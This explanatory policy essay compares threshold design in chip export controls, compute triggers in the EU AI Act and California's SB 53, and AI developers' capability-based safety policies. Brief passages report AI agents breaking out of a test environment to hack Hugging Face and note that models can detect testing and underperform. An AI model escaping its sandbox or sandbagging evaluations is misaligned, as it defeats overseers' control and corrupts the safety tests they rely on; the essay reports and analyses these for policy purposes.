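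A cap on total quantity suits hazards that add up across units, which is true of AI chips but not drones. BIS's January 2026 rule capped shipments of each chip to China at half the volume shipped to American customers. Officials can impose a cap at once if they already see every sale through licences. The typical mistake under a cap is that a harmless buyer is refused for applying after the quota has run out. Firms also have reason to apply early and ask for more than they need. Because BIS tied its cap to domestic sales, the amount allowed for China grows with the American market.

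Charging for access works best for harms that are small, numerous and acceptable if paid for, such as the extra fuel an inefficient car burns. It works poorly against a weapons programme, because a government with a strong enough reason to buy will pay. The United States nevertheless agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Regulators can arrange such a charge quickly, but a flat percentage is the same for harmless and dangerous buyers and gives the maker no reason to weaken the chip. It also gives the government that collects it a financial interest in approving sales. At 25 per cent, the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter would yield $600 million.

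Dropping the control is the right choice when buyers can easily get the same thing elsewhere, or when the control does more harm than the products would. The legal change can take effect immediately, as it largely did for encryption in January 2000. It lets dangerous buyers get the product along with harmless ones, unless the regulator keeps restrictions on particular buyers, as the United States did. Firms can sell the full version everywhere, though they may leave the weakened one in use for years.

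### How long the gap lasts

The chip cases show how much faster a designer can move than a regulator.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First chip rule, October 2022 | Nvidia confirms the A800 | 1 month |
| First chip rule, October 2022 | BIS issues the revised rule | 12 months |
| Revised rule, October 2023 | Press reports samples of the H20 | 3 weeks |
| Revised rule takes effect, November 2023 | Government sends the H20 letter | 17 months |
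| H20 letter, April 2025 | Press reports the RTX 6000D | 4 months |

Nvidia designed the H20 to satisfy a rule and had samples of the chip before the rule's general effective date. BIS was even slower to respond to the renting of chips. After the 2022 rule, a commenter warned that Chinese firms could avoid the controls by using computers in other countries. BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. It announced a rule 37 months later.

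Every sale is legal until the regulator acts, and customers keep the chips they bought before the new rule. At the low end of Patel and colleagues' estimate, Nvidia shipped 200,000 A800s and H800s to China, enough for 97 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3.

Buyers can also stockpile between the announcement of a restriction and the day it takes effect. Companies commenting on the 2022 rule asked for longer notice so they could study the text and adapt their compliance systems. BIS agreed that notice reduces confusion, but said a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It gave 30 days' notice for most of the 2023 changes, but Goujon and Kleinhans note that the restrictions on the chips themselves took effect sooner, on 23 October, six days after publication.

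Shortening the notice period prevents only the last sales before a new rule takes effect. A maker that ships 20,000 chips a month sells 240,000 during 12 months of drafting. Cutting the notice from 30 days to 6 prevents the sale of about 16,000 more.

### "The very next day"

On 2 December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a defence forum in California that if a firm redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line that enables them to do AI", she would "control it the very next day". *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023) notes that she singled out Nvidia, which had already responded to the revised rule with three new chips.

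The government restricted one of those chips, the H20, 16 months later rather than the next day, and Raimondo had left office by then. Her speech suggests that a lack of money was one reason. She complained that BIS had a budget of $200 million, about the cost of a few fighter jets, and asked Congress for more.

Raimondo argued that a threshold serves a purpose, and that a firm which meets the threshold while defeating the purpose should expect no protection from it. According to Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*, she wanted to reach a point with industry "where we say our national security goal". Chipmakers would then have to design for that goal instead of the nearest threshold. She was unsympathetic about lost revenue, and said "such is life" of the chief executives in the audience who had been "a little cranky" with her over the controls.

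A threat like Raimondo's can work without a new rule if firms believe it. Goujon and Kleinhans had read the October 2023 rule as a signal to chip designers: "don't even bother" developing a fast chip for China, because "the rules will catch up". They thought it had ended AMD's plans for Chinese versions of two chips, but Nvidia went ahead with its own. A believable threat also gives Chinese buyers a strong reason to order before the ban arrives, which Raimondo didn't mention.

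Chipmakers reply that they obeyed the test the government published. Nvidia said so about the A800 in 2022, and in November 2026 it called its H200 shipments to China "legal and authorized", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the testimony of Huang, who had stepped down as chief executive that month. The industry says it accepts boundaries but needs to know where they are. Companies that commented on the 2022 rule asked BIS to consult them before publishing, partly because the government doesn't fully understand commercial supply chains.

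Huang also defends the sales themselves, arguing in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) that restrictions could help Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, build a protected market. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, disagrees, saying that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Senator Elizabeth Warren was harsher at a hearing on 3 December 2026. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records her accusing Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk". However, that hearing was mostly about chip smuggling, which breaks the published test that the A800 and H20 met.

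The chipmakers broke no rule by designing to the line, but regulators can still move it. BIS had said openly that it would review its control parameters over time, and Goujon and Kleinhans warned in November 2023 that anyone selling high-end chips to China would have to allow for the risk of new limits. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on the H20 was therefore a foreseeable risk, even if nobody could have foreseen the date. The industry has a better complaint about how the change was made, since a letter with immediate effect gave Nvidia no chance to run down its stock.

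### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated the same choice, as one between rules and standards. A rule fixes what the law requires before anyone acts, such as a ban on exporting chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more without a licence. A standard leaves much of that to later judgement, such as a ban on exporting chips that would materially help a foreign military. Raimondo was in effect asking chipmakers to treat a rule as a standard.

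*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. A rule costs more to write than a standard, because the government has to investigate in advance where the line should go, but it costs less to apply. Under a standard, each firm has to work out what is required, and officials or courts then have to decide whether the firm got it right. The better choice depends largely on how often the question comes up.

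Suppose a numerical rule for chips costs $3 million to research and write, while a general standard costs $500,000. Checking a product against the rule costs $1,000, and judging it under the standard costs $51,000. The rule saves $50,000 per product, so it is cheaper overall for more than 50 products. If makers keep designing around the rule and the government has to research a new one every year, each rule must cover more than 50 products to be worth the expense.

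On cost alone, then, a numerical threshold makes sense for thermal cameras, which many firms sell in many models, and less sense for AI chips built for China, of which there may be only a handful a year. Kaplow also notes that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can cheaply find out what it requires. This is usually an advantage of rules, but a mixed one here, because the makers of sub-threshold products know exactly what the rule requires and do only that.

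Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how simple or complex the law should be. The 2022 test failed largely because it was crude and didn't cover any chip with slow enough links. A more complex rule can cover more of the hazard and still let every exporter know in advance whether a chip is covered. The January 2026 policy combines a rule with a standard. Published limits determine which chips get case-by-case review, in which officials judge each sale.

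### Does discretion do better?

In principle, an official who judges each case can refuse a chip that is 1 per cent below a limit and approve a harmless one above it, but case-by-case judgement has so far worked less well in practice.

One worry is over-compliance, where firms give up legitimate business because they can't tell what a law forbids. Commenters told BIS that the complexity of the 2022 rule would lead smaller companies to restrict sales it didn't cover. Others said that vague limits on what Americans could do for Chinese chip factories might lead employers to keep American staff out of permitted work, or not to hire them at all. BIS rejected the claim that hardly anyone could understand the rule, but it clarified and narrowed the limits on American staff. These were predictions and complaints from interested parties, who gave no count of lost sales. They also concerned a published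 rule, so official discretion isn't the only cause of over-compliance. Still, the complaints about staff concerned words such as "support" and "facilitating". The regulations define "support", but commenters found its scope unclear, and firms that can't tell what it covers have to guess how an official will read it.

The evidence on lobbying is stronger. Huang had lobbied hard before the government let the H200 into China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that the head of BIS later told staff to approve some exports of the chip over other departments' objections. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, also relying on unnamed officials, report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion of chips to China in May, August and November 2026, but that the Commerce Department stalled each time.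 A spokesperson denied part of their account and didn't immediately comment on the rest.

The licensing figures give a firmer basis for judgement. Broadband Breakfast reports that BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese-linked companies by 11 May 2026, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested. Officials were therefore not approving everything. But 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Defense Department has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. The chance to consider who is buying is the main advantage of case-by-case review over a performance limit, and here it didn't keep the chips from those buyers. (An approval isn't a sale, and Nvidia stopped shipping with many approvals unused.)

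Discretion also makes sudden reversals easy. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and promised licences for it in July. In May 2025 it also announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a wide-ranging set of chip controls from that January. The announcement left exporters unsure whether the older controls still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance that settled the point about a year later, on 31 May 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that the older controls did apply, because they dated from 2023 and the decision not to enforce the later rule did not cover them.

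Politics can affect published limits too. The January 2026 numbers fit AMD's MI325X too closely to be a neutral estimate of danger. But anyone can compare a published number with a data sheet, whereas licensing decisions are mostly secret. When a commenter asked for figures on pending, refused and returned applications, BIS answered that the law generally requires it to withhold such information, with exceptions for congressional committees. The public learned of the 879,868 approvals because one of those committees released them.

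Congress now seems to want officials to have less discretion. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three export bills to the annual defence act. One would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Under such a ban, officials could not grant exceptions under pressure from a chipmaker, but they would also find it harder to correct a badly drawn definition.

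Overall, discretion has worked best as a quick, temporary measure and much less well as a substitute for deciding what the government wants to prevent. A regulator who uses it can limit the harm by publishing the criteria, setting an expiry date and releasing totals of approvals and refusals.

### A chip 2 per cent below the limit

Suppose a rule covers chips that score 1,000 or more on a performance measure. A firm releases a chip that scores 980. In tests, the new chip trains AI models at 90 per cent of the speed of the firm's original chip, which the rule keeps out of the target country.

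A margin of 2 per cent below the threshold suggests that the firm designed the chip to the line, but it matters more that the new chip delivers 90 per cent of the original's performance. A training run that takes 60 days on the original takes 67 on the new chip, or the developer can finish on time by buying 11 per cent more chips. If the rule is meant to hold back training, it now has very little effect.

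The official should next look up the original's score, because the remedy depends on it:

- **The original scored 1,089.** Speed fell in step with the score, so the measure is sound. If there is good evidence that the danger begins at about 1,000, the official should accept the chip. If someone simply copied the limit from the original's data sheet, the official should lower it. Halving the original's speed would take a limit of about 545, which would also cover every harmless chip between 545 and 1,000, so the official should count those first.
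- **The original scored 4,000.** The firm gave up three-quarters of the score and only a tenth of the speed. The score is a poor proxy, and the official needs to find the property that kept the chip fast and measure that.

In the harder case, where the original scored 4,000, suppose the firm can ship 20,000 of the new chips a month. If a revised rule takes 12 months, the firm delivers 240,000 chips, which do the work of 216,000 originals. A letter sent within a month limits the total to 20,000. The official should send the letter to this firm and any other known to be preparing a similar chip. The letter should give exact figures for the newly controlled property, so that the firms can tell what remains legal, and it should expire after a year unless a published rule has replaced it.

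While the letter is in force, the official can draft the new measure and ask independent engineers to design the best chip that would pass it. If their chip trains models at 85 per cent of the original's speed, the draft will fail as the old rule did. If it trains them at 40 per cent, a developer would need two and a half times as many chips to match the original, and the draft is probably worth publishing. Customers who want a few chips for other work could go through a notification tier.

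Either of two facts would change the answer. If a foreign supplier already sells chips that reach 85 per cent of the original's speed, in large numbers and at a similar price, a developer denied the new chip would need only about 6 per cent more chips, and the official might as well accept the new chip. If the firm can make only 500 chips a month, 6,000 will have left the country by the time an ordinary rule is ready, and the official may reasonably decide to skip the letter and give the industry proper notice.

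## Setting compute triggers in AI law

Lawmakers cannot directly measure how dangerous an AI model is, just as BIS could not with chips, so the European Union and several American states use training compute as a proxy when regulating the most powerful models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute trigger is a legal duty that begins when a model's training compute passes a stated number.

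### The numbers in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will, which can be before training begins. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the duties apply while the Commission decides. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

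California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to the California Department of Technology, a developer counts as "large" if it also had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 10²⁶ too. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

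| Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| EU: model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| California: model above 10²⁶ | Publish a high-level transparency report |
| California: model above 10²⁶ and revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks |

An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The revenue test has little to do with that hazard. It spares small firms the paperwork, but it would also spare a new company that has billions from investors and no sales.

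The threshold of 10²⁶ operations predates California's law. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order, since revoked, and BIS used it in the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, combined it with a training cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, partly because he doubted that regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

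A developer that passes the compute trigger does not have to report everything that goes wrong. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which is separate from the compute trigger (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

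### Estimating a training run

For a conventional language model, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the sum of two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

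The model is 10 per cent below the EU line. With 17 trillion tokens it would have been above it.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. At 40 per cent of peak, this run would take 5,000 H100s about 53 days. It would cost about $13 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed, $2 per chip-hour. A run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, so that threshold leaves out many more developers than the EU's.

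The two methods can give different results for the same model, such as DeepSeek's V3. Training V3 took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the chip-hours and speed that its engineers reported. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ if it counts only the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. With all 671 billion parameters, it gives 6 × 10²⁵, six times the EU line. The European Commission recommends the formula only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. V3 is not dense, so the highest estimate does not apply, and the model was well below the line.

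The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. An estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ could therefore mean a true figure of up to 11.7 × 10²⁴, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. To be sure of staying below it, a developer would have to aim for about 7.7 × 10²⁴. A developer can cross the threshold by accident, like the owner of a drone near 250 grams, but it can keep counting during training and must notify the Commission if the total passes 10²⁵.

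The Commission counts every operation equally, so training at 8 bits instead of 16 does not lower the count. But in BIS's total processing performance metric, an 8-bit operation has half the weight of a 16-bit one.

### What counts towards the total

Suppose that 600 billion of the 15 trillion training tokens in the example are synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. That model also has 100 billion parameters, and the developer kept only a tenth of its output. Generating the full 6 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission counts this compute, including the part used for discarded text, if the data is not publicly accessible. The total then rises to 10.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

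If the developer publishes the synthetic data, the Commission does not count the compute used to generate it, and the total falls back to 9 × 10²⁴. The Commission excludes this compute because it may be impossible to tell published synthetic text from other public text. But this means the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on whether its developer has released a data set.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways to get more capability from less training compute. The Commission has since published guidelines that address some of these methods.

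Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. If a law counted only the original training run, a developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁴ operations and do the rest as fine-tuning. The EU and California both count fine-tuning by the developer, along with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's better answers.

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related ways of reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A distilled model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore match one that took nearly 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train from scratch. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. The exclusion is understandable, because counting that compute would put even a tiny phone model over the threshold if it had been distilled from a giant one,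 but it is probably the largest gap in the EU count.

Developers can also start from an existing model's weights, or enlarge a small model and continue training it. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving from enlargement at 20 to 76 per cent. The Commission counts the compute behind the old weights towards the new total, but when another firm makes the changes, that firm normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If another firm adds 2 × 10²⁴ to the 9 × 10²⁴ model, the total is 11 × 10²⁴, but the addition is only 22 per cent of the original, so on this test neither firm has the duties for a systemic-risk model. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the Commission could decide a particular case differently.

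A model can also make up for less training by using more compute when it answers, for example by trying many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can often replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. That would be too expensive for a service with millions of users, but someone who wants a few dangerous answers could afford it. Neither the EU nor California counts this compute toward its threshold.

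| Source of capability | EU guidelines | California's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Training behind reused weights | Counted | Apparently counted |
| Training of a larger model used for distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Writing unpublished synthetic data | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Writing published synthetic data | Not counted | Not mentioned |
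| Research that leads to better methods | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Computing when people use the model | Not counted | Not mentioned |

### Design or drift

A model can fall below a compute threshold because its developer wanted to avoid the law, which makes it a sub-threshold product like the A800. It can also fall below through drift, as more efficient training lets developers get more capability from the same amount of compute without trying to avoid the law.

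There seems to be no documented case of a developer sizing a model to stay below a compute trigger. Pistillo and Villalobos describe what the laws would allow and don't report any firm doing it. DeepSeek's V3 is a poor candidate because its training used less than half the EU limit and the company had other reasons to limit compute, including a shortage of chips.

The incentive is also weaker than it was for Nvidia. Nvidia usually could not sell a chip above BIS's threshold to China, whereas a provider can offer a model above 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe once it accepts the extra duties. A leading developer that already evaluates its models has little reason to make them less capable just to avoid those duties.

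Smaller developers that release their models openly have more to lose from crossing the threshold. The EU exempts free and open-source models from several documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. Any bunching is likely to be among these models, just below 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It would be hard to detect because the models are few and many developers do not publish their training compute. Better evidence would be that, soon after a law took effect, a developer stopped a planned training run early or moved work into a category that does not count toward the threshold.

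Drift is much better documented. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter there, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

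Under California's law, Anthropic is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above 10²⁶ operations. But the National Law Review describes the transparency report as a duty for each new or substantially modified frontier model, and a Claude model below that threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The same model may well be above the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower.

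### More models above the line

Forecasters have mostly warned of the opposite problem, that fixed lines will soon cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from estimates that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025, and 2 had passed 10²⁶. They projected the world's spending on AI computing, assumed that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023, and counted the results:

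| Line | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Some of these models will be available only in other countries, such as China, and so would not be subject to the EU or US rules. The forecast relies on outside estimates of training compute, and Kaplan writes that the public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. If estimates for other developers are also too high, fewer models will exceed the thresholds than Kumar and Manning expect.

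However, the forecast and Anthropic's disclosure can both be right. Developers can spend more on computing every year while getting more from each operation. A fixed compute threshold then covers a growing number of models that are no longer remarkable and misses some remarkable models that fall below it.

### A cheap first filter

The best argument for using compute as a trigger is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, because they have to reserve the chips. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, and researchers have found that performance tends to improve predictably as compute increases.

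Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use a compute threshold only to identify models for further scrutiny. Exceeding the threshold would lead to notification and to checks such as tests and risk assessments, whose results would determine which safeguards the model needs. They also want regulators to update the threshold and supplement it with other measures.

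Critics object that a compute threshold leaves out too much. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, observes that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that the EU threshold gives providers a reason to get their models below it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) also raises the opposite concern, that a threshold drawn too broadly burdens fairly harmless models.

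When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than covering a harmless one. Covering a harmless model takes some of the developer's time, and officials can exempt it at the next stage, but a dangerous model that is missed may never be reviewed. The threshold should therefore be low, and models that turn out to be ordinary should be easy to exempt. The EU's design is closer to this than California's because its threshold is lower and providers can contest the classification.

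When assessing a definition, the California Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold is simple and helps developers predict whether they will be covered, but outsiders have difficulty verifying compute, as the mistaken public estimates for Claude show.

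### The EU's power to designate

Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include compute, benchmark results and the number of business users.

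Suppose the model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations matches the best models on sale because its developer distilled it from a larger one. The scientists could alert the Commission. If the Commission then designated the model, the provider would have the full duties from the moment it was informed. After six months, the provider could ask for a reassessment if it had new reasons. A designation, like an is-informed letter, does not change the published threshold.

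The Commission can use the power only if it notices the model. In principle, the law classifies any model that matches the most advanced ones as a systemic risk, whatever its training compute. But according to the guidelines, until the Commission adopts further criteria, providers have to notify it only on the basis of training compute, so a provider below the threshold can wait for the Commission to act. The Commission can ask most providers of general-purpose models for technical documentation, but open-source providers below the threshold do not have to prepare it, even though their models are the hardest to withdraw after release.

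The Commission published the guidelines before the duties began to apply, and the guidelines list no designated models. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any since. Until it does, developers have little basis for judging how close to the frontier a model below 10²⁵ FLOP can come before the Commission designates it.

### Raising the number or lowering it

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, which is faster than amending the law, but Rijo still gave the same figure in October 2026. In California, the Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, and new ones every year. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, count which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s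 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November.

Officials have reasons both to raise and to lower compute thresholds. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models above their thresholds or raise the thresholds over time. But as training becomes more efficient, developing a dangerous ability takes less compute, which is a reason to lower them.

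Kumar and Manning examine a line that moves with the industry, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would keep the workload steady, at a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. It would also lose track of a fixed danger sooner. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in training efficiency at about sixfold a year. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is also the size of the largest run, and that the largest run grows 4.5 times a year:

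| Time from now | Compute needed for the ability | Fixed line | Moving line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 12 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 18 months | 0.7 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |

The fixed threshold covers the ability for about 15 months, and the moving threshold for only about 8. A moving threshold makes sense if the main worry is the unknown abilities of the newest models, but it is the wrong choice for a known danger, such as help with making a weapon, because that danger does not lessen when better models appear.

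An early draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, as measured by common benchmarks. The law would then have still covered models that reached this performance with less compute, but developers would have had to predict their models' benchmark results, and the legislature dropped the clause.

Developers are discussing a measure that falls between compute and capability tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better algorithms lower the loss just as more compute does, so a developer could not avoid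 such a limit by training more efficiently. But Kaplan, who welcomes the idea with reservations, notes that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. If the limit covered only pretraining loss, a developer could stop pretraining just short of it and then put its remaining effort into reinforcement learning, much as Nvidia put faster memory into the H20.

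## Setting capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so several AI developers have written safety policies based on models' abilities. A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability at which such a policy requires stronger safeguards. It is more closely tied to the hazard than a count of training operations is, but no data sheet shows whether a model has reached it.

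### An ability, a test and a safeguard

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 sets one threshold at AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Once a model can do this, Anthropic promises to filter users' requests and the model's answers, control who gets exemptions, continually try to break the filters, and protect the model's weights from theft.

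Anthropic has a separate threshold for new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it lets a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs do work that would otherwise require hiring one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, lists the main categories as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is similarly built around Critical Capability Levels.

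The policies are vaguest about how models will be tested. BIS told exporters exactly how to calculate total processing performance, including which bit length to use. Anthropic, by contrast, writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and according to the commentary, OpenAI's framework does not discuss the details of its tests either.

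### The firm on both sides of the line

The main difference from export control is that the firm that builds the product also sets the threshold, chooses the test and interprets the result. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a report on the company's risks every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. The same two people propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. OpenAI relies on advice from a Safety Advisory Group made up of its own leaders. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on AI risk, finds that the company's framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside.

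Nvidia had to make the H20 much slower to get it below BIS's performance threshold. An AI developer can also stay below its own threshold by making a weaker model, but it would be easier to run a test that misses some of the model's capabilities or to rewrite the threshold. Under California's law, large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, but they choose the thresholds themselves.

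### Taking the ability out

A model that really lacks the dangerous ability serves the policy's aim, whatever the developer's motive. Moonshot tried to produce one by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33 per cent.

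The new model therefore kept about nine-tenths of the score it would otherwise have had. Without the removal, the score would have risen 57.5 points in one generation. It rose 48, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the hacking ability probably survived because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Removal may work better for weapons biology, which few paying customers need.

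Moonshot then published the model's weights in November, so anyone with enough hardware can train it further. Putting the missing material back could be cheap. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example cost about $13 million to train in full. Training it on another billion tokens of text about cyberattacks would take 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 420 hours on one H100, and cost around $840 at the same rental price.

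Training a model once on the missing documents might not fully restore the ability, because a model may use a subject better when it has seen it throughout training. But an attacker has other options, such as pasting the documents into a prompt. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore try to restore the ability and test the result. Testing only the released model would be like testing a slow thermal camera without checking whether software can speed it up. If the weights stay private, outsiders can retrain the model only with the developer's permission, so the removal lasts unless someone steals the weights.

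Developers are unlikely to use this method for every threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, an ability they badly want. Using the method for these thresholds would mean removing the ability that is most valuable to the company itself.

### Tests that miss the ability

Suppose a policy requires safeguards once a model can complete a certain cyberattack at least half the time. If the model succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt per task will find it far below the threshold. But an attacker who can make 50 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and can usually tell which attempt worked.

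Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of many answers or letting the model reason in writing before it answers. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities was low. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and underperform, which makes a low score even weaker evidence of low capability.

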